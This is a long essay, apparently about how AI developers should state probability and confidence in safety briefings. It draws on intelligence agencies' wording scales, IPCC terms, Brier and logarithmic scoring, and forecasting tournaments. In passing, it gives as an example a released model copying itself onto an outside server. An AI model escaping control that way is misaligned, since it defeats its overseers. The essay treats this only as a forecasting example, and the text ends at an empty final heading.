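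Each case gave a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the compound. It then gave three short statements, each of which the researchers varied at random. In these statements, analysts had little or a large amount of reliable evidence, disagreed minimally or significantly, and did or did not expect further investigation to change their estimate substantially. These three factors are the meanings of "confidence" that Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish in their theory.

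Officials' support for acting varied significantly with the probability, the amount of disagreement and the prospect of new information. The effect of the amount of reliable evidence on support just missed significance (p = 0.06). Its largest effect was on how hard officials thought the action would be to defend in public. The prospect of new information affected willingness to wait at least twice as much as it affected any other answer.

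The officials also combined the statements sensibly. The table shows their average support for gathering more information, on a scale of one to seven.

| | New information could change the estimate | New information would not change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted more investigation when it seemed likely to help, whether or not the analysts agreed. When it didn't seem likely to help, they were more willing to act, unless the analysts disagreed. A single "low confidence" label in the briefing would have hidden the difference between these situations.

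The experiment does not prove that officials treated probability and confidence separately, because an official who lowered the 75% after reading "little reliable evidence" would also have become less willing to act. But if officials had only been lowering the probability, each statement would have changed all the answers in much the same proportions, and it did not.

Writers can also separate the three meanings. In a second experiment, 1,000 online participants made political forecasts and then rated the evidence behind each one, the room for reasonable disagreement and the chance that further study would change their answer. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. When forecasting Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election, they reported plenty of evidence and little chance of changing their answer, but unusually wide room for disagreement. They had no training in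 this, so drafters of safety briefings could presumably do it too.

### What hypothetical scenarios leave out

Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that a survey cannot reproduce the pressures of a real decision or show how much support a real proposal would get. Changing one thing at a time lets an experiment show that a statement about disagreement can matter, but not how much it would matter in a forty-page document among a dozen other findings.

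Participants were also only advising others, by rating whether "decision makers should approve this proposal". They did not approve anything themselves, and nobody would have blamed them if the raid had failed. A shift on a seven-point scale also does not show how many approvals would become refusals. Average support for the hostage raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52, but both figures are above the midpoint, so the average official leaned towards the raid in either format.

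The direction of the effect could change with the setting. An officer considering a rescue knows that hostages may die if it is delayed. Delaying an AI release usually does commercial harm instead, and the person approving it may have spent months working towards the launch. No participant in these experiments was in that position. Such a person could read a 5% risk as tolerable because it is small, or as alarming because they had taken "very unlikely" to mean something even smaller.

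In real decisions, decision-makers can also ask questions. Before the bin Laden raid, President Obama asked why two of his advisers had given such different odds. Michael Morell, the CIA deputy director, who had given the lower figure, explained that the counterterrorism team trusted its methods after a run of successes, while his own experience with the Iraq weapons estimate had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser take this account from Morell's memoir, so it rests on one participant's recollection. If both advisers had said "likely", the president might not have known they disagreed.

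## Checking the words against what happened

Osama bin Laden was in the compound, so the 95% estimate that President Obama heard was closer than Michael Morell's 60%. But one outcome is weak evidence of who judged better, because 60% may have better reflected what the agency knew. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that when a candidate with a 70% chance loses an election, it is hard to separate poor judgment from bad luck. With several hundred forecasts of 70%, it is possible to count how many came true and see whether the share is close to 70%.

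### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Friedman and colleagues recount that Kennedy took it as favorable odds. The invasion failed, so the forecast was reasonable if the phrase meant 30% and poor if it meant 60%. Most published forecasts state probability this vaguely, according to *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, and they often describe the event itself just as vaguely.

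A required vocabulary supplies the missing number. ODNI notes in its directive that clear meaning lets people assess a judgment's accuracy once they have the necessary information. The judgment also needs a definite event and a deadline, as the British standards recommend. No outcome would clearly disprove "The model is unlikely to pose a serious risk", even though "unlikely" has an official probability range. "The model is unlikely to copy itself onto an outside server within a year of release" can turn out to be right or wrong.

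### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which researchers used in the officials' experiment. It equals (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose an author believes the probability is p but reports f. If the belief is right, the expected Brier score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The p(1 − p) term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the author's wording can't change it. The (f − p)² term is the penalty for reporting something other than p, and it is zero only when f equals p. An author who wants a good score therefore does best by choosing words that match their belief. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives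 a short proof that the Brier score is strictly proper.

The formula also measures the accuracy lost when a word replaces a number. An author who believes an event is 58% probable and reports that number expects a score of 0.58 × 0.42, or 0.244. The American scale requires the term "likely" instead, and a reader who takes the middle of its 55–80% band will understand 67.5%. This worsens the expected score by (0.675 − 0.58)², or about 0.009, to 0.253. For an author who believes 67%, the same word makes almost no difference. Chance can hide the loss in any one case. If the event happens, "likely" scores 0.106, which is better than the 0.176 for 58%, the author's actual belief.

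The IPCC's nested ranges are harder to score. Scoring "likely" (66–100%) at its midpoint of 83% would judge an author who meant "at least 66%" on a figure they never chose. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, explain that proper scores reward truthful single probabilities but are inadequate when a forecaster honestly holds a range. In their scheme, the decision-maker first tells the forecaster how they will resolve the range, such as by averaging it or assuming the worst case. An approver could announce in advance that they will use the top of the reported band as the probability of any danger.

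### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Between March 2005 and December 2011, analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, using nine values from 0 to 100%. These numbers were in the internal versions of their reports but did not appear in the finished ones. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) had outside experts establish what had happened in each case.

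Even in this unit, almost a third of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts could not be scored properly. About 16% had no numerical probability because they used words such as "could" or "might". Of those with one, about 20% described the event too vaguely to tell clearly whether it had happened. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts remained.

These forecasts were very good. Their average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% were on the right side of an even chance. Mandel and Barnes break the score into three parts:

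- The uncertainty of the questions was 0.240. An analyst who gave every event the overall rate of occurrence would get this score.
- Discrimination, the ability to separate events that happened from events that didn't, improved the score by 0.182.
- Calibration error worsened it by 0.016.

An analyst who gave the overall rate as the probability every time would have been perfectly calibrated but, like a briefing that described every risk in the same words, would not have distinguished the events that happened from those that didn't. An approver should therefore ask for figures on both calibration and discrimination.

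The calibration error came mainly from underconfidence. Analysts who said 75% could usually have said 90%. Mandel and Barnes tested a correction that made this change and similar ones along the scale, and the typical gap between stated and observed rates fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. It also changed 10%, the analysts' figure for "very unlikely", to zero. That improves a Brier score, but in a safety briefing it would present a small danger as impossible. The scale had no value between 0 and 10%, so we can't tell from the study whether these analysts could distinguish a 5% risk from a 0.5% one.

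Underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect the analysts were cautious because they had to defend each judgment to their managers and to skeptical readers. The vague forecasts don't explain the good results, since counting every "could" and "might" as 50% raised the average score only to 0.097. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a larger follow-up, translated verbal terms into numbers for the 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts that could be coded, and again found good calibration with underconfidence.

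Other officials err in the opposite direction, toward overconfidence. In Friedman's surveys of NATO and partner-country officials, statements that participants called 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they called 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. These were quick answers to questions on many subjects, while the Canadian forecasts were made by specialists and reviewed by their managers. Neither result shows which way a developer's safety team would err, so the team would have to score its own forecasts.

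Few institutions check their probability language against what happened. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations don't track their accuracy and so don't know what biases they have. According to Friedman, US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting accuracy data, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

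### What rounding to a few words costs

Friedman and colleagues tested whether rounding forecasts to a few steps makes them less accurate. It should not if Kent's "poets" were right that fine distinctions between probabilities are bogus in world politics. The test used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament paid for by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The project called the top 2% of performers each year "superforecasters". Friedman and colleagues replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the step it fell into and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

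| Rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven terms | 0.7% worse | 0.5% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% worse | 0.5% worse | 40% worse |
| Three steps, like confidence levels | 12% worse | 5.9% worse | 236% worse |
| Two steps, like "we judge" with no likelihood term | 31% worse | 15% worse | 562% worse |

A few questions inflate the superforecasters' average losses. Their median loss was 1.7% under the directive's terms and 55% on a three-step scale. By either measure, coarse scales lose the most information from the most accurate forecasters.

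For ordinary forecasters, using the directive's seven terms worsens a typical score of 0.153 by only 0.7%, or about 0.001. This is the best case, because the calculation assumes a reader who takes every term to mean the middle of its band, and real readers don't. Even with such a reader, using a confidence level in place of a likelihood term worsens the score far more.

Rounding to seven equal steps worsened superforecasters' scores much more than rounding to the directive's seven unequal ones, because of what happens at the ends of the scale. Equal steps round every forecast below about 14% to 7%, which turns a well-founded 1% into 7%. For forecasts in that lowest step, the superforecasters' scores became 86% worse on average, compared with 1.8% in the middle step. Friedman also told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.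 Among forecasters as a whole, though, rounding slightly improved the median score for the lowest step, because many of them had been too sure that things wouldn't happen.

Precision therefore helps only people with the skill to use it, but others can learn that skill. Forecasters who had taken an hour of training in probability, worked in teams or answered more questions could make finer distinctions. Education and numeracy made no significant difference.

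Every forecaster in the tournament answered in percentages, so rounding their answers shows only how much information is lost when an estimate is put into words. These results are consistent with the experiment in which officials scored 14% worse with percentages than with words, because the officials went wrong earlier, when they made the estimate.

### Risks below one in a hundred

Neither the American scale nor the IPCC's distinguishes among risks below 1%. In a hypothetical example, the chance that a released model will cause an accident that kills 100,000 people could be 1 in 200 or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives an expected harm of 500 deaths in the first case and 1 in the second.

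| | Risk of 1 in 200 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC term | exceptionally unlikely | exceptionally unlikely |
| Expected deaths per release | 500 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one accident in 100 such releases | 39% | 0.1% |

A reader who takes the midpoint of the IPCC's band, 0.5%, will be right about the larger risk but will overstate the smaller one 500-fold. An American analyst who rounds both risks up to "remote" and uses the midpoint of that band, 3%, will estimate 3,000 expected deaths for each.

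The difference barely affects the Brier score. Mistaking either risk for the other adds 0.000025 to the expected score, about 1/360 of what calling 58% "likely" adds. *The problem with the Brier score* illustrates the weakness with an event that has a 10% chance. A forecast of zero scores better (a penalty of 0.01) than one of 25% (0.0225), although most people would consider 25% a fair attempt and zero a failure. People intuitively compare probabilities by their ratio, but the Brier score uses their difference.

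A logarithmic score fits such risks better. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the author gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, calling the 1 in 200 risk 1 in 100,000 adds 0.026 to the expected penalty, while calling a 1 in 100,000 risk 1 in 200 adds 0.005. The added penalty is therefore about five times as large for understating the danger as for overstating it. An author who says zero and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, which is a problem in practice. In the Good Judgment data, 19% of forecasts were exactly 0 or 100%, and Friedman and colleagues had to change them to 1 and 99% before they could use this score.

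The vocabulary could change to let authors state odds, such as "1 in 200", or only the order of magnitude. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a forum post on how finely forecasters can distinguish probabilities, describes converting probabilities to odds and then rounding the odds. Rounding to the nearest power of ten never misstates a small risk by more than about a factor of three. With this rounding, the two invented risks become 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, with expected deaths of 1,000 and 1. A separate scale for rare harms could use tenfold steps, as European medicine leaflets do, but label each step only with its numbers, because patients badly misread "rare".

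People given a finer probability scale may still lack the knowledge to use it. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about a tournament on threats to humanity, describes estimates of tiny probabilities as unstable. People usually treat these probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about such an event. In one survey, college graduates put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at a median of 5%. When the question gave examples of low probabilities and asked for odds, the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

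An approver who sees "1 in 100,000" should therefore ask where it came from. Testers would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a success to support that figure directly, and 200 attempts support only "below 1 in 67". If no other evidence supports a lower figure, the author can report that limit and add that the true figure may be far smaller. Alternatively, the author can build the estimate from steps that testers can measure separately, and state the assumption that links them beside it.

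### The appeal of safe terms

Suppose an author believes that a danger has a 10% chance of occurring, which the American scale calls "very unlikely". If the danger occurs, the phrase will look wrong, although this should happen about one time in ten. "Roughly even chance" would not look wrong whether or not the danger occurred, so when nobody scores the forecasts, the vaguer term protects the author and has no downside for them. A Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes the vaguer term. If each term is read as the midpoint of its band, "very unlikely" adds less than 0.001 to the author's expected score and "roughly even chance" adds 0.16. ODNI's directive tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments to minimize the risk of being wrong, but without scoring, they have no incentive to follow that instruction.

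Mandel and Barnes found that the Canadian analysts made few forecasts between 40 and 60%, where the researchers would have expected many if the analysts had only been playing it safe. The analysts' caution was milder, such as giving 75% to an event that should have been given 90%. Caution may also explain some of the 16% of forecasts that had no number.

In a safety briefing, the safest term for the author is probably "very unlikely" or "low" rather than one from the middle of the scale. "Roughly even chance" of a disaster would stop a release, and "no risk" would be a promise that someone could later hold against the developer. If the true risk is 1%, there will be no disaster 99 times in 100, and in those cases nobody will learn whether the author should have written 1% or 20%.

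*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster can protect an average Brier score by skipping uncertain questions, even when he knows the exact probability. To protect an average of 0.09, which is 0.1 × 0.9, he should answer only when the probability is below 10% or above 90%. A drafter with such a record would have a reason to omit the dangers that most need discussion. The remedy is for someone else to set the questions and require an answer to each. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, includes a prompt with similar requirements. The model must distinguish 0.6 from 0.7, may not answer "uncertain", and may give 0 or 1 only if the outcome is truly impossible or certain.

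### When there are too few outcomes

One-off catastrophes have no track record, and some thinkers, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, doubted that unique events can have probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) counter with the view that every event is unique in some way, depending on which class of events one compares it with. Forecasters have earned good scores on elections and wars, which are also unique, but they answered hundreds of questions, and some of the events they were asked about happened while others did not.

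Because disasters are rare, forecasters can score well without skill. If each release carries a 1 in 200 risk of an accident, someone who always writes "zero" will average a Brier score of 0.005, about 15 times lower than the Canadian analysts' score (lower is better). It would take about 600 releases without an accident to rule out a risk of 1 in 200 at the usual 5% level. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows by simulation that, with few cases, even a forecaster who gives the true probabilities can by chance score worse than one who always gives the average rate.

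One substitute is to score predictions about smaller events that happen often enough to check. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tests a method that uses between 100 and 1,000 test queries to predict how often a model will misbehave when it receives many more. The researchers estimate the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behavior, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to the worst queries in a larger set. They could forecast especially bad queries even when the test contained none. The average error on a logarithmic scale was about 0.8, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for a simpler method.

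A developer could publish such forecasts before release and score them a month later. The score would show whether the developer's extrapolations work for the kind of queries it sampled. It would be weak evidence about attackers who write new kinds of queries, or about harms that involve more than one bad answer.

Accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to catastrophes either. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. Participants' accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores can't show whose estimates an approver should believe. On some questions, simply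 predicting no change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned improbable events that did not happen.

The rule would have failed badly on AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and domain experts 8.6%, that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The four outcomes probably share a cause, so the forecasts amount to fewer than four separate mistakes. They still give an approver a reason to distrust a low estimate that depends on a capability arriving late.

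People may be able to link small events to large ones better if they agree on the link beforehand. The tournament's organizers plan to ask people who disagree about a long-term risk to name nearer events that would change their estimates. Suppose an author puts the risk of a disaster at 1% and says it would rise to 5% if the model passed a certain test within six months and fall to 0.5% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent only if the author believes the model has about an 11% chance of passing, since 0.11 × 5% + 0.89 × 0.5% is about 1%. The 11% can be scored six months later, and enough such predictions give the author a track record. The 5% and the 0.5% remain matters of judgment, but the author can no longer quietly leave the rating at "very unlikely" if the model passes.

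## How institutions have used their own vocabularies

Forecasts can be scored only if they are stated as numbers. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began printing percentages beside its judgments, but the practice lasted only a few years. Most other institutions have kept to words, and they have a mixed record of using them.

### The Defense Intelligence Agency's trial of 1976

Readers of intelligence reports pressed for better ways of conveying uncertainty. In June 1973 Andrew Marshall, who worked for Henry Kissinger, wrote to the heads of the CIA and DIA that their methods were unsatisfactory, and enclosed a research paper on alternatives, most of them numerical. Pentagon officials took up the complaint, and one wrote in 1974 that readers had "an uneasy feeling about many of the unqualified conclusions" they received. The most persistent critics were Robert Ellsworth, the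 deputy secretary of defense, and Anthony Cordesman, whose office evaluated intelligence products for the Pentagon. Cordesman objected that analysts buried the limits of their evidence in footnotes and annexes.

DIA's own leaders were sympathetic. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, its director until shortly before the trial, had worked under Sherman Kent. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who took over in May 1976, told Marchio that both men thought intelligence analysts could be more precise "if the weatherman could use numbers".

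From January 1976, analysts added two ratings to judgments in selected notices, appraisals and estimates. A percentage gave the probability that the judgment was valid, and a letter gave the analyst's confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium, C for low). A rating of 70% and C meant that the analyst thought the judgment was probably valid but had low confidence in the sources.

At the end of the trial, DIA asked 750 readers of the notices what they thought, and 128 replied. A majority favored the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in the information and made their own briefings more credible. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. They thought expressions of uncertainty were most useful in reports on current events, less useful in estimates and least useful in basic reference material.

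Only 17% of the readers replied, so a majority of respondents could have been as few as 65 people, fewer than one in ten of those DIA asked. Readers who cared about the subject were probably the most likely to answer. The survey also measured how useful readers found the numbers, not how accurate the numbers were, and greater confidence in a judgment helps readers only if the judgment is sound.

In July 1976 DIA extended percentages to all major judgments in its notices and dropped the letters that rated confidence. It also arranged courses on assessing and expressing uncertainty. The agencies later made a version of the confidence rating compulsory.

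The percentages continued until at least August 1977 and probably for about two years after that. Marchio found no document that explains why they stopped, but he suggests several causes. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. The next director, Eugene Tighe, had doubted in 1975 that explicit statements of uncertainty "could be done or would be useful". Congressional investigations, budget cuts and foreign crises distracted the agencies. Several analysts in the trial also warned that percentages could make a hunch look more precise than it was.

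Readers were divided too. A 1978 White House budget office report recorded that one group of Pentagon customers praised the percentages. In a 1977 study, none of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed mentioned such scales as an example to follow. Most seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", although, according to the study, the words did not mean the same thing to everyone.

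Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote notices at the time, gave the most useful explanation. He told Marchio that percentages did not always work well, partly because some analysts lacked training and the agency did not consistently track whether judgments proved accurate. Without that record, neither supporters nor skeptics could show whether the percentages were well calibrated, so the argument was about taste and depended on who was in charge.

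Numbers reappeared occasionally. A 1983 estimate on the Soviet space program used a five-step scale from "very low" (less than 10%) to "very high" (more than 90%), and at least four estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds or percentages. An AI developer that wants numbers in its safety briefings should require them in its procedures and score their accuracy from the start, because the executive who asked for them may leave.

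### Counting the words

Researchers can check how closely authors follow a vocabulary by counting its words in finished documents. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, examined 50 expressions in the key judgments of US estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. Her thesis adviser, Kristan Wheaton, explains in *Saying One Thing And Doing Another* (2008), a post on the blog Sources and Methods, that she sampled 20 estimates from each decade, 120 in all. The most common expression by far was "will", as in "X will happen", with 717 uses, or about six per estimate, and its frequency hardly changed over the decades.

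"Will" expresses certainty, which intelligence officials say they never have, and the current American scale stops at 99%. A former analyst replied to the post that he and his colleagues had felt obliged to give readers a clear best guess, even when the information was muddled. Wheaton agreed with the aim but thought a probability word and a statement of confidence would serve it better. Wheaton's *Looking at the Fine Print* reports a thesis in which estimates with probability words were accurate about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for estimates with words of certainty. If that result holds generally, readers should trust estimates that use "will" less than those that use "probably".

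Kesselman also counted how often analysts used the nine terms that the National Intelligence Council had approved by 2006. They relied on "probably" and "likely" and used the others rarely or never. Those two words are synonyms on the modern scale, so in practice the analysts used about one step of it. They were not breaking a rule, because the council settled its list only near the end of the period, and for most of that time nobody required them to make finer distinctions.

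IPCC authors had to use a set vocabulary and print its terms in italics, so the terms are easy to count. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, found 3,191 of them in the physical science volume of the fifth assessment (1,979 confidence levels and 1,212 likelihood terms). They numbered the confidence levels from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the average in the summary for policymakers was 3.3, slightly above "medium". They ranked likelihood terms from 1 to 6 by how much certainty each conveys, so that "very likely" and "very unlikely" count the same, and the average was 3.5. Results were similar in other parts of the volume, and the strongest ratings made up no more than 8% of the total in any of them.

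Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone remarkably conservative, given the overwhelming agreement among scientists that people are changing the climate. They offer three reasons:

- The IPCC's guidance tells authors to report improbable but serious outcomes, so one quantity can collect several ratings. The volume rates the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide as "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5°C, "extremely unlikely" below 1°C and "very unlikely" above 6°C.
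- The research is complex.
- Authors expect politically motivated attacks.

However, the contrast with the scientific consensus is weaker than it looks, because the consensus concerns one broad claim while the ratings cover thousands of narrower ones. The count also excludes the most certain findings, which authors may state as facts without a rating.

An average of "medium" doesn't show that authors wrote "medium" by habit, because a mix of levels can produce almost the same average as writing "medium" every time. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence levels were "low" to "medium", and the rest were at other levels.

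### What drops out of a summary

Janzwood compared the summaries of three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and frozen regions, with their underlying chapters. Confidence levels made up 79%, 94% and 98.5% of the uncertainty terms in the three summaries for policymakers. Uncertainty terms also became more frequent, rising from an average of 4.3 per page in the fourth assessment's summaries to about 11 in those of the two 2019 reports.

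Ratings of low certainty were fairly common in the chapters but nearly disappeared from the summaries. The 14 authors and officials Janzwood interviewed described this as deliberate. Space was short, and one author expected governments to ask, "if we have low confidence in this, why are you telling us about it?" Interviewees said that authors had to defend vigorously any low-confidence finding they wanted to keep in a summary. Even if every "high confidence" rating in such a summary is accurate, the summary as a whole can make the field look more settled than it is. The harm could be greater in a safety briefing, because a poorly understood danger may be the one that should delay a release.

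Authors also merged findings when they summarized a chapter. Two related claims that the chapter rated separately might become one broader claim with a single rating. One author said the team kept a clear trail from the merged rating back to the evidence, but a reader who sees only the summary can't tell which part of the claim is weaker.

Some ratings had little to do with the evidence. Several authors described adding the terms late, after they knew which findings would go into the summary, and one had been strongly encouraged to end every section with a rated sentence. Authors' backgrounds also mattered. In the 1.5°C report, one chapter had 42% of the authors who came from the IPCC's physical science group and 71% of the likelihood terms. Part of this difference is legitimate, because physical scientists work with models that produce numbers. A few authors also used "likely" in its everyday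 sense without noticing, even though readers are told to take the word as a probability.

### When repetition is a warning sign

In a paper that ODNI released, National Intelligence University researchers noted an apparent default to "moderate" confidence in most products, but gave no count. They suggested that clearer criteria might reduce the habit, so they apparently attribute it to vague definitions.

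When authors use one rating by default, readers can learn less from each rating. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If authors use "low", "moderate" and "high" equally often, each rating can carry up to 1.58 bits on average. If 90% of ratings are "moderate" and the rest are split evenly, the maximum falls to 0.57 bits, about a third as much. These are upper limits because ratings chosen at random could be just as varied but would give readers no information about the evidence.

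Giving many findings the same rating can also be accurate. A developer that runs the same well-designed test on 20 similar tasks and gets similar results should rate all 20 findings alike. To check whether the repetition is just habit, an approver can ask a reviewer to grade the evidence for each finding without seeing the developer's ratings. If the developer rated all 20 "moderate" but the reviewer finds that half rest on hundreds of varied trials with a positive control and half on a handful of prompts, the shared rating hides an important difference in the evidence. If the reviewer also grades the findings alike, the repetition is justified.

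Comparisons over time work the same way. When a developer adds a much stronger test and the confidence level stays the same, whoever assigned the level should be able to explain why. The approver should also ask for the findings left out of the summary, because the special reports show that selecting findings can make a summary uniform even when each rating in it is sound. Scoring forecasts against outcomes would help with likelihood terms, but not with confidence levels, which make no predictions that an outcome could prove wrong.

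### "Low confidence" in public argument

Confidence levels are meant to help a reader weigh a judgment. In 2025, US officials used them to win arguments.

On June 22, 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and within hours President Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" them. A preliminary DIA assessment then leaked. People who knew its contents told Fortune (2025) that Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were largely intact, and that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the attack. The underground halls at Fordo, the most deeply buried site, had survived. According to CBS News' *Pentagon officials defend success of U.S. strikes on Iran amid intel leak* (2025), the assessment suggested a delay to Iran's nuclear program of only months.

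DIA had rated the assessment "low confidence". It relied on information from about a day after the strikes, and DIA had not coordinated it with other agencies. A DIA official told reporters that it was "not a final conclusion" (The Independent, 2025). The rating thus reflected early and incomplete information, which analysts should expect at that stage. Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?* explains that damage assessments often take weeks and cites the 1999 Kosovo war, in which NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks. Months later, a team on the ground confirmed 93 hits and only 26 tanks completely destroyed.

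The White House treated the low-confidence rating as a refutation of the assessment. It called the assessment "flat-out wrong" and put the rating in the headline of a press release, *CNN Spews Fake News Based on Leaked Low-Confidence Intel* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that the assessment had gaps and depended on "linchpin assumptions", meaning that if one was wrong, everything else was too. He then said the same document acknowledged "likely severe damage" (Iran Watch, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman Gen. Dan Caine Hold News Conference*).

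Weak evidence for a delay of months gives little reason to accept or reject that estimate, and it doesn't support the claim that the sites were "obliterated". The low confidence rating should have made officials less sure of every account of the damage, including their own. Hegseth also couldn't consistently dismiss the assessment for its low rating while relying on its finding of severe damage, unless the analysts had rated that finding higher.

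The officials who contradicted DIA gave no confidence levels. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, cited "a body of credible intelligence" that the program was severely damaged, and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that the sites would take years to rebuild. The CIA released no evidence for its statement (Defense One, 2025). Just Security objects that such statements give outsiders no way to judge the sources, the corroboration or the analysts' confidence. Only DIA had disclosed a weakness in its assessment, and people discussed only that weakness. The same could happen in an AI company if a safety team reports a danger with "low confidence" and a product team asserts that the model is safe without giving a confidence level. An approver can prevent this by requiring both teams to rate their confidence in their claims.

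The same rating had received a different response five months earlier. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one, though both remained plausible. It based this judgment on a reassessment of existing information, and "more likely" could have meant 51% or 75%. Several other US agencies had earlier favored a natural origin, also with low confidence. In April 2025 the White House nevertheless opened a web page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of COVID-19".

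In the Iran case, officials emphasized "low confidence" to reject an unwelcome judgment, while in the COVID-19 case the qualification was dropped from a welcome one. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit Jeffrey Lewis's complaint about the 2007 Iran estimate. The agencies already had several written definitions of "low confidence," and these did not prevent either reading.

### "High confidence" on Russia and the 2016 election

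The argument over Russia was about whether analysts had justified a confidence rating. In December 2016, US agencies assessed Russia's campaign to influence that year's presidential election. They judged that President Vladimir Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and harm Hillary Clinton, and that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in the last judgment, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had moderate confidence.

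The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2020) called the differing confidence levels "justified and properly represented". Ratcliffe ordered another review in May 2025. In the resulting *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), CIA analysts concluded that the judgment "did not merit" high confidence and that NSA's rating fitted the standards better. According to the assessment's annex, high confidence generally requires "high-quality information from multiple sources", but the assessment emphasized a single classified report and left out some credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

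Whether "high" confidence was justified depends on the definition. The 2007 text box also allowed high confidence where the nature of the issue made a solid judgment possible. Most analysts in 2016 had reasoned that in a two-person race, hurting Clinton meant helping Trump. The CIA's reviewers called this reasoning plausible and sensible, but an inference. Someone could argue that it justified "high" under the 2007 wording, but the 2016 definition left less room for that argument.

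The first draft put the "aspired" judgment in one finding with Putin's other two goals, which several good sources supported. NSA and a few others objected, so the authors separated it and gave it its own ratings. Otherwise, a strong rating would have covered a weaker claim, as can happen when IPCC authors merge findings. Readers could see from the disagreement in the final text which of the three claims needed more scrutiny.

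Reviewers also disagreed about the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports about Trump. In 2020, the senators found that analysts had not used it to support any judgment. In 2025, the CIA's reviewers found that the main text listed the annex summarizing the dossier as a supporting point for the "aspired" judgment. Agreed definitions of confidence can't settle a dispute about which evidence analysts used.

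The 2025 review called the overall assessment "defensible" and did not conclude that the "aspired" judgment was false. Lowering a confidence rating from high to moderate is a claim about the basis for a judgment. Newspapers drew opposite lessons, both compatible with the review. The Japan Times reported that the review found no reason to retract the claim, which put Ratcliffe in a difficult position with a president who had called Russian interference a hoax. The Washington Times (2025) presented the review as criticism of how the agencies had reached their finding.

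### The retractions of 2026

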